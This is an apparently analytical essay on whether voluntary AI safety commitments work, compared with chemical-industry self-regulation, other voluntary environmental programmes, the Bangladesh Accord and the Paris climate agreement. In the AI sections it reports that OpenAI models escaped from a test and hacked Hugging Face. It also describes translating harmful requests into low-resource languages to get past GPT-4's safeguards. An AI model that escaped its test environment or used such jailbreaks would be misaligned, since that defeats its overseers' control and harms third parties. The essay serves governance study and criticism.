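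The researchers accepted that low scores may be natural, since aviation has had decades of practice while the oldest AI framework dates from 2023. But they also criticized many of the promises as too vague, by any standard, for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

Meta's February 2025 framework offered protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had set some numerical thresholds but had no procedure for using them in release decisions. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group. The institute campaigns on AI risk and its reviewers grade strictly, but these criticisms rest mostly on public documents.

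*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is more positive. It finds that companies are moving from principles and voluntary commitments towards specific requirements for research, testing and deployment. Both assessments can be right. The documents have become longer and more detailed, partly because California and the EU now require some developers to have them, but the companies still make the most important decisions themselves.

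### Has a framework ever stopped a release?

If the frameworks constrain companies, they should occasionally delay a product. A few delays may be examples, but in most cases it is unclear how much the framework contributed.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the danger thresholds in its policy. Zhang and colleagues report that it activated stronger protections, called ASL-3, which made the weights harder to steal and the model harder to jailbreak, meaning to trick into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic did what its framework required and still released the model. But METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic also revised the framework that month, narrowing the range of insiders whom its security had to stop. This made the security requirement easier shortly before Anthropic had to meet it.

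OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, saying it needed time for more safety tests. It released the model in August, after finding that even a version it had trained for misuse stayed below the "High" threshold in its framework. The framework probably influenced this decision, though the delay lasted only a few weeks.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In June it released a version with more safeguards to the public. Anthropic's voluntary policy was probably not the reason for these precautions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the thresholds in that policy concern weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and automated research. Anthropic's thresholds for hacking are in a separate document that it wrote to comply with the law.

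OpenAI made the most expensive decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A commitment to hold back a valuable model is the kind of hard promise that Downs and colleagues would want to see a company keep.

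It is less clear that OpenAI was keeping a promise here. The framework it published in 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but no separate one for failing an alignment test. The framework also calls for safeguards against misaligned models once they are capable enough, so it may have contributed to the decision. The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release at a leading company, but weaker evidence that a public commitment can.

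### Late reports and delayed access

Companies also promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental. About three weeks later, it published the model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. It also finished its safety framework in August, three months after its own deadline.

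The White House text set no deadline for these reports, so publishing one after the model's release is not a clear breach. But a safety report is much less useful by then, because it can no longer influence the decision to release the model.

Governments had trouble getting early access too. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four large developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given the British institute the access it expected. The institute did an early test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet within about two months, so the problem may partly have been that the arrangements took time to work out.

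Disclosure is rarer still for AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 agents, only four of which have their own published safety document. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no results from outside testers for 23. The index includes products from companies that signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so it is better evidence that safety reporting has not spread through the industry than that signatories broke their commitments.

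### Pauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited a collective action problem, since a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger rises so gradually that no single step seems alarming.

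The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Google had already written a year earlier that its adoption of its own framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards in response to risks that other developers' models already create. It may do so only if it announces the change publicly, the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards remain stronger than theirs. Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's conditions are stricter than what Russell describes, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

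The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high contains no exception for competitors. A company that would go ahead because a rival has done so no longer stands by that promise, even if the situation never arises. However, signatories may change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute's table on the Seoul commitments still lists all four companies as having signed and published a framework, which is a very limited measure of whether they kept their promises.

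Anthropic's argument has some force, because the world may be no safer if the most careful developer stops and the others continue. But this was equally true when Anthropic made the commitment in 2023. The main difference is that its models are now much closer to the thresholds, so a pause is a real possibility. This fits Downs and colleagues' prediction that, without enforcement, parties keep easy promises and give up hard ones. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher similarly blames the arrangement more than the people, since companies write their own rules, judge their own performance and fall behind competitors if they slow down.

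In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several leading companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify, and none offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute says the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

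### Safeguards before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI then began rewriting its safety framework, and that the company's Astra model had come close to the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking.

The breach exposed a gap in what companies had promised. They had told the White House that they would test their systems before release, but the damage happened during testing. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards during development, but only for models that had reached the critical level or that OpenAI expected to reach it. The Future of Life Institute had already criticised companies for neglecting the period before release. OpenAI disclosed more about this period than any other company, telling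 the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs, which a company would be unlikely to accept just for show. But OpenAI introduced the monitoring after an embarrassing attack on another company, so it is better evidence of the effect of incidents than of the effect of pledges.

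### Who could check

Homewood and colleagues write that usually only the people who carry out a company's safety framework know whether the company is following it. The public doesn't know, nor do many of the company's staff or even its board. They propose that an independent reviewer check, as accountants and security firms do in other industries. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

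A company with an undemanding framework would easily pass a compliance review, because the reviewer checks only whether the company follows its framework. In the least ambitious version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces that a review took place, publishes none of the findings and delays nothing because of them, which would come close to theater. In the most ambitious version, reviewers examine technical systems as well as documents, and the company holds back some work until it has fixed the main problems.

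The same difficulty affects the promise to share information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident they had discussed. This looks like progress since Wang and colleagues' study, but the only evidence available to outsiders is the forum's own announcement.

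### The New Delhi company commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cover usage data and language testing, but they contain no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a model. A company could find that its model works badly in Amharic, publish the result and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

The promise on usage data required little that was new. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Such data could help governments plan for changes in employment, a reasonable aim for a summit about the benefits of AI, but publishing it does not limit what a developer may build.

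The language tests could matter more for safety than they seem to. Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that translating a harmful request into a language such as Zulu often got past GPT-4's safeguards. A company that tested its safeguards in such languages might find similar weaknesses before its users did. But the commitment is about how well the systems perform, so a company can meet it without testing the safeguards.

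## What older voluntary corporate programs achieved

AI companies have been making public safety promises for only about three years, and outsiders can see little of what the companies do to keep them. Researchers know much more about older voluntary programmes, especially those on pollution. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belong to a programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years.

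### Responsible Care

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes list more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, much as AI companies choose their own risk thresholds. Each company also sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive.

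King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company or plant. This second test also showed no benefit from membership, but it rested on little data because few companies joined or left during the period.

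Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over those years, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction and credited Responsible Care, even though non-members were improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members, which then cut their emissions, so the comparison may miss some of the programme's benefit.

Dirty companies may also have joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted for this selection effect by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure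 does not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant. Using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

The method fails if Dow uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no average change in pollution relative to plant size, though some calculations showed increases of 7 to 9 percent. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

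The programme did much better at reducing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented. Perhaps companies tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion injures their workers, stops production and gets into the news, while a little extra pollution does not.

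Critics blamed the poor results on pollution on the lack of outside checks. By 2002 an industry representative was responding by citing a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside auditor. King believes his research with Lenox helped change the programme, as he writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

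But certification does not seem to have helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, and a company could have one while still emitting as much as before.

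### How the success of 33/50 shrank

The EPA started its 33/50 programme in 1991 to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies joined. They did not have to set a numerical target and could drop out without a penalty. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

Mazurek shows in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* how much of this success came from the choice of starting year. By 1994 releases had fallen 51 percent since 1988 but only 28 percent since 1991, when the programme began. Congress's auditors estimated that companies outside the programme had made about 38 percent of the reductions. The Montreal Protocol's binding rules on two of the 17 chemicals were also reducing releases.

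Researchers then tried to work out how much of the remaining decline the programme caused. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) compared participants with other chemical companies, allowing for differences between them, and concluded that joining led to a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) looked at 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme.

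Vidovic and Khanna (2011) later reached the same conclusion for individual plants in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* They studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Some plants had also sent the EPA their own commitments, but these were not associated with lower releases. The comparison can't detect changes that head office ordered at every plant, so it doesn't prove that 33/50 was useless. Other researchers still find an effect, particularly among companies that had been inspected before joining.

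The prospect of fewer inspections gave companies another reason to join. The EPA promised participants no special treatment, but *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) cites a finding that inspections of participants fell by 6.6 percent while inspections of other companies rose by 8 percent.

A later programme in Ohio suggests that being invited to join a voluntary programme can affect a company's emissions more than joining it. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and set themselves five-year goals, and 44 accepted. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that the invited plants cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined. The plants had learned from the invitation that the state was watching them. Some of the fall may have been chance, since plants with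 unusually high emissions in one year often emit less later.

### ISO 14001 and the Global Compact

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard launched in 1996, has a better record. To be certified, a factory must review its environmental practices, make named people responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. In the early years, setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site. Certified sites also undergo further audits.

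In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certification by the end of 2001. The average facility was breaking air pollution rules for 11.4 percent of 2000 and 2001, or nearly three months. After allowing for each facility's past record and its likelihood of joining, they estimated that certification cut this by 7.7 percentage points, or a little under two months. Some of the improvement could be leniency, because regulators decide who counts as breaking the rules, and the regulators they interviewed thought highly of ISO 14001. However, one of them said that very few regulators would give a certified facility an automatic pass.

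Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others, a result that leniency cannot explain. The benefit is probably uneven. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, studied makers of vehicles and other transport equipment. They found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the top 10 percent of emitters and had no effect on waste that factories sent elsewhere.

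Outside audits accompanied better results in ISO 14001 but not in Responsible Care. This may be because factories chose to pay for ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association required all its members to get certified, including those that wanted only the certificate.

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, requires much less. Companies endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption, and report each year on their progress. The Compact has expelled thousands of companies for failing to report, but nobody checks whether the reports are accurate. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members with non-members among about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members improved only on the more superficial measures of human rights and environmental performance, and did worse than non-members on the costly, fundamental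 ones. Dropping a profitable supplier that mistreats its workers costs a company more than adopting a human rights policy.

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes in 2008. Non-participants improved their environmental performance about 8 percent more than participants overall, and 24 percent more where participants monitored themselves. Darnall said non-participants may have set themselves stronger goals, and that some participants took the credit without really adhering to the programme's goals (Environmental Protection, *Study*, 2008).

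### A reputation that everyone shares

A chemical company benefits from public trust in the chemical industry even if it has done nothing to earn that trust, so it can free-ride on competitors that make expensive improvements. The temptation is greatest for little-known companies, which have little reputation of their own to protect. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, probably because a bad industry reputation hurt them most.

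Poor performers have different reasons to join. After an accident, a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. Membership also makes good and bad companies look alike, so campaigners can't easily tell which ones to press. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes adverse selection (the wrong companies join) from moral hazard (companies make less effort after joining).

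In principle, a bad company has less reason to join if an auditor will expose it, and a member has more reason to keep its promises if it could be expelled. But an association that depends on its members' fees may not want to lose members, and American competition law limits how far it can punish them. A board member of the association behind Responsible Care described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the program had not expelled any company for poor performance by the time King and Lenox wrote.

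Potoski and Prakash also point out that a demanding standard may attract few companies, or only those that already meet it, while hundreds can join a lax programme without changing what they do. Incentives don't fully solve this problem. Resources (2007), the magazine of an American environmental think tank, summarised research on programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Tax relief and similar incentives persuaded many more companies to join energy programmes, but even the strongest of these programmes cut participants' emissions by less than 10 percent, and the typical reduction was about 5 percent.

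### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors for a voluntary European programme had inspected at least two of the factories inside, but their job did not include checking the building's structure.

Within weeks, clothing companies began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations. More than 200 eventually joined, most of them European. They agreed to pay for independent engineers to inspect their suppliers' factories and publish the results. The companies had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out. Unlike the members of Responsible Care, they had signed a contract, so the unions could take a company to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award.

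The unions used this power in 2016 against two companies that they accused of doing too little to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs.

The engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and found tens of thousands of hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded columns. Many factories missed their deadlines, but by the end of the first agreement in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the initial inspections. The Accord did not cover boilers, and in 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory it had inspected, killing 13 people.

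The contract may deserve less credit for these repairs than defenders of binding agreements often give it. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival programme set up by Walmart, Gap and other North American companies, gave unions no right to take the companies to arbitration, yet it reported at the end of 2018 that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs. The two percentages cover different factories and dates, so they don't show that the Alliance did better. Both programmes sent in engineers, published their findings and cut off factories that refused to make repairs, and this pressure on the factories may have mattered more than the unions' power over the buyers.

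*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Laura Boudreau, 2024) supports that explanation with an experiment involving 29 clothing buyers and 84 of their suppliers in Bangladesh. The buyers enforced a local law on workplace safety committees at half of the factories, chosen at random. Those factories complied with the law more fully and became slightly safer, with no loss of wages or productivity. The contract may still have been important for keeping buyers committed after the public lost interest, but neither the experiment nor the repair figures can measure that.

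### What carries over to AI

Free-riding should be less of a problem in AI than in chemicals because only about twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments. Each of the largest would suffer a good part of the harm if the public turned against AI, and journalists notice when one of them breaks a promise. Poor performers were the keenest to join in chemicals, but there is little sign of this in AI, where the early signatories of the White House commitments scored highest for what they disclosed.

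The kind of harm matters more. If 19 of 20 chemical plants cut their emissions, the air is much cleaner, but if one of 20 AI developers releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the other 19 cannot make up for it by being careful. So a programme that improves the average company by 5 or 10 percent would offer little protection against such an event.

Responsible Care's record on accidents is more encouraging, because AI companies also have selfish reasons to avoid some disasters. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach suggests as much. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that happen often enough to measure, and nobody can use their method to estimate whether a programme prevents a catastrophe that has never occurred. A company may also have less to fear from misuse than from an accident, because investigators may never trace the harm back to its model.

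Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI than chemicals are, because it has few operators and a single accident can damage all of them. American operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and which King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care. The institute has twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite researchers who credit the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but who also note that nuclear operators faced little competition and that a powerful regulator backed the institute. AI developers compete fiercely, and if an industry body is worried about a model, most governments cannot order the developer to withdraw it.

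AI also has no measure comparable to tonnes of emissions. The law made every chemical plant report the same chemicals in the same units, and without that data King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care was failing. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Counting how many AI companies have published a safety framework is like counting how many chemical companies have adopted the right management practices without measuring their emissions.

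An AI version of the Bangladesh Accord would need someone with the right to enforce it and enough leverage to make companies comply. Governments and other large customers could write safety promises into the contracts under which they buy AI. They would need to choose promises that an arbitrator could check. An engineer can tell whether a fire exit is locked, but experts disagree on how to tell whether a model is safe, so a promise to release only safe models would be hard to enforce. A promise to give outside testers 30 days with each model before release would be much easier.

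## Lessons from the Paris climate agreement

The climate agreement that governments adopted in Paris in December 2015 uses a system called pledge and review, in which each party sets its own target and the parties periodically report on and examine progress. (The AI summit in Paris nine years later was a separate event.) This system is milder than having an arbitrator judge governments' promises to one another, which they rarely allow. Some of the agreement's results are now known, so it gives an idea of what a similar system might do for AI.

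### Binding procedure, self-chosen targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries legally binding limits on their emissions. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, when it was clear that it would miss its target. The Paris negotiators wanted nearly every country to take part, so they made the procedure binding and left the targets to each government. It works like this:

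- Every country must submit a national pledge and then a new one every five years. It must adopt policies aimed at meeting the pledge, but it does not break the treaty if it falls short.
- Each new pledge should go further than the last. The negotiators wrote that it "will" do so, whereas they used "shall" for legal duties, so many lawyers treat this as a strong expectation.
- Every two years, countries report on their emissions and progress. Outside experts check the reports but may not say whether a pledge was adequate. Other governments can then ask questions.
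- Every five years, the parties take stock of their collective progress, without grading individual countries. They finished the first stocktake in 2023.
- A committee of 12 experts takes up cases in which a country has not submitted a pledge or a report. It can offer help and put the failure on record, but it has to be "non-punitive".

The agreement rates high on Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation for paperwork and low for results. American officials insisted on this difference. Hours before adoption, they noticed that a clause on emission cuts by rich countries used the word "shall". Such a legal duty would probably have needed the Senate's approval, which President Obama could not get, so the organisers changed the word to "should" and called it a correction.

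### The record so far

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports every year on the gap between what countries promise and what the Paris agreement's goals require. In the latest report, from October 2026, the world is projected to warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if countries fully carry out their current pledges, and by 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. When governments adopted the agreement, UNEP projected about 3 to 3.5°C. Expected warming under actual policies has therefore fallen by 0.2 to 0.7°C, but it is still far above the agreed goal of "well below" 2°C.

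The projection based on pledges has recently worsened. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put it at 2.3 to 2.5°C, but a third of that year's improvement came from a change in how UNEP does the calculation, as Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* explains.

Emissions are still at record levels, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they have grown by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, down from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015. The new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions would have to fall by 24 percent to keep warming below 2°C, and by 45 percent for an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

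UNEP's estimate of the 2035 emissions gap fell from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion in a year, but Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to the report, warns that this is no sign of progress (Rogelj, 2026). UNEP now measures the gap against a less ambitious path because the old one can no longer be achieved. The choice of baseline also made the American 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals look more successful than it was.

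Countries have broken even the binding part of the agreement. New pledges were due on 10 February 2025, and *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (Dunne, 2025) reported that only 13 of the 195 parties had published theirs. The 182 that missed the deadline produce 83 percent of the world's emissions. *Almost all nations miss UN deadline for new climate targets* (Perry, 2025) counted ten on time, using a UN database. About two thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges by the 2026 report, so most governments eventually did what the treaty required, but the deadline had little force.

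Rogelj also points out a pattern that Downs and colleagues would have predicted: many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and those on track typically chose targets much weaker than what they would achieve under current trends anyway.

### How much was cheaper technology?

Some of the fall in expected warming would have happened without the agreement. Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than forecasters expected. The price of solar panels had already fallen by more than half in the five years before the Paris conference, largely because Germany had subsidised demand and Chinese manufacturers had built huge factories. Once solar power was cheap, electricity companies had a reason to build it whatever their government had pledged.

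Cheaper technology could plausibly account for most of the improvement, but any precise share would be a guess. Governments helped make the technology cheap, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Some of those policies are older than the agreement, and governments adopted others at least partly to meet their pledges. Researchers can't isolate the agreement's effect by comparing members with non-members, as they did for chemical plants, because until this year almost every country was a member. The few exceptions, such as Iran and Libya, are too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

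### A laboratory test of pledge and review

An experiment can provide the comparison group that the real world lacks. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students in Germany play a game in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, everyone in it lost €20. Each chip above 50 reduced the risk of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

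Above 50 chips, each additional chip given saves every player an expected €0.40 (2 percent of €20) and earns them another €0.05. That makes the chip worth €0.45 to the player who gives it and €2.25 to the group. An expensive chip costs its owner €1, so each player is better off keeping it, even though all of them would be better off if everyone gave.

The players first set a group target, then announced individual pledges, then contributed in two rounds. They could see one another's choices after each stage, and neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6 at one of three points: after the pledges, between the two contribution rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

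Groups with a review pledged more, and most set higher targets, but their contributions were only slightly larger. The increase was largest in the groups that reviewed one another at the end, which contributed 19 percent more than groups with no review. This lowered the average risk of losing the €20 from 84 to 62 percent. The improvement would be valuable if real, but it fell just short of statistical significance. With nine or ten groups for each version of the game, Barrett and Dannenberg could easily have missed a modest effect.

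Players who pledged little reliably contributed little. It was much harder to predict what players would contribute after a high pledge, because some kept it and others gave hardly anything. When two players contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more got a worse grade from other players in the final review. AI companies may face something similar, since critics can quote more from a company with a detailed safety framework than from one that has promised almost nothing.

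The most successful groups had almost no free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg defined as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The least successful groups averaged more than one and a half free riders each. When the other players saw these low contributions, they cut their own in the second round.

The students had some advantages over governments. They all pledged in chips, whereas countries have expressed their climate pledges in terms of total emissions, emissions per unit of GDP or reductions from a forecast, which makes it hard to tell who is promising more. A group of five is also easier to hold together than a group of 195. But the students were strangers with no voters or journalists watching, so they didn't face the public pressure that the agreement's supporters are counting on.

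### Does breaking a pledge cost a leader support?

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) tested the effect of that pressure in survey experiments with national samples of Americans. Participants read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. The researchers randomly varied whether the government kept the promise, whether foreign countries criticised it, which countries did so and how the government replied. They then asked whether participants approved of the government's actions.

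Foreign criticism made people more supportive of keeping the pledge, mainly when the government had made some progress but fallen short. It had little effect when the government had kept its promise or made no effort. Tingley and Tomz had expected the no-effort result, because earlier research shows that people already disapprove of a government that ignores its commitments, so foreign critics would only repeat that view. A defiant reply did little to help the government, but an apology removed much of the damage. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries.

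These results probably overstate the political damage from breaking a pledge. The researchers told participants about the broken promise, but most voters would never hear of it. An opinion given in a survey also may not affect how someone votes. Republicans responded less to foreign criticism than Democrats and independents did, so it may have the least influence on supporters of the presidents most likely to abandon the agreement.

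People who work on climate policy are more hopeful. In a survey of diplomats and other experts, 57 percent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on their own country's climate policy. Support for stronger measures is narrower. UC San Diego Today's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* reports that experts from rich countries with strong institutions were the most likely to see trade measures linked to climate performance as legitimate, while others saw them more as a threat to cooperation.

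### Two American withdrawals

President Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement. The treaty requires a long notice period, so the country remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. The United States rejoined the following February under his successor, Joe Biden. Trump began the withdrawal process again when he returned to office in January 2025, and the United States left for the second time a year later.

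The agreement has survived both US withdrawals as an institution. No other country left after the first, and many governments submitted new pledges while the second was under way. But the agreement did not stop the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, from reversing its policies. UNEP estimated that the second withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. The world would now warm by 2.1°C in the most optimistic case, if countries meet all their pledges and long-term net-zero targets. Rogelj says this is worse than last year's figure mainly because of changes in American policy. Trump could have made those changes without leaving, since the agreement has no penalty for missing a target.

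Because the Paris agreement's targets were not binding, Obama could join without the Senate and Trump could leave without anyone's permission. An AI agreement that an American president joined in this way would be just as easy to abandon. An American exit would also damage it more than it damaged the Paris agreement, because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

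AI's closest equivalent to pledge and review is the reporting system that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Organisations that develop advanced AI answer questions based on the code's 11 actions, including how they assess risks, report incidents and share information (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The OECD publishes the answers.

The OECD opened the system in February 2025, after a 2024 pilot with 20 organisations. Thirteen companies had committed to take part by then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Seven were Japanese, perhaps because Japan began the process, and six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The list did not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

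The OECD analyses the reports but does not certify them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that companies are encouraged to update their reports every year, and that the OECD does not endorse the companies it lists. The answers are also hard to compare. UDLAP, a Mexican university, found that some organisations described specific models while others described company-wide practices, and that some marked questions as "not applicable". Participants said, however, that reporting had clarified who was responsible for what inside their organisations, which is a modest benefit.

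Participation seems to have stalled after the first round, which produced 25 reports. On 4 May 2026, more than a year after the launch, the number of organisations with a published report was still 25, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched a second version, which OECD (2026) says should attract more organisations, particularly small and medium-sized ones. That may well increase the total, but fifty small companies would add less to the system than one of the missing frontier developers would if it joined.

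Organisations can now report whenever they like, and the OECD will include those that did so by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. A bigger weakness is that the companies describe their current practices but make no pledges and set no targets for the following year. Someone who compares two of a company's reports can therefore see what changed, but not whether the company did what it had planned.

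### What an AI version would need

A full pledge-and-review system for AI would need a fixed cycle, outside review and a common measure for comparing pledges.

The regular cycle is the easiest part of the Paris agreement to arrange for AI. The AI summits take place at irregular intervals, but governments or companies could agree at a single meeting to report every year, or whenever they release a major model. The climate agreement's five-year cycle would be far too long, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. Companies may also be more punctual than countries. More than half of the Seoul signatories published their safety frameworks by the deadline or soon after, perhaps because a company can approve a document faster than a government can settle a national climate plan.

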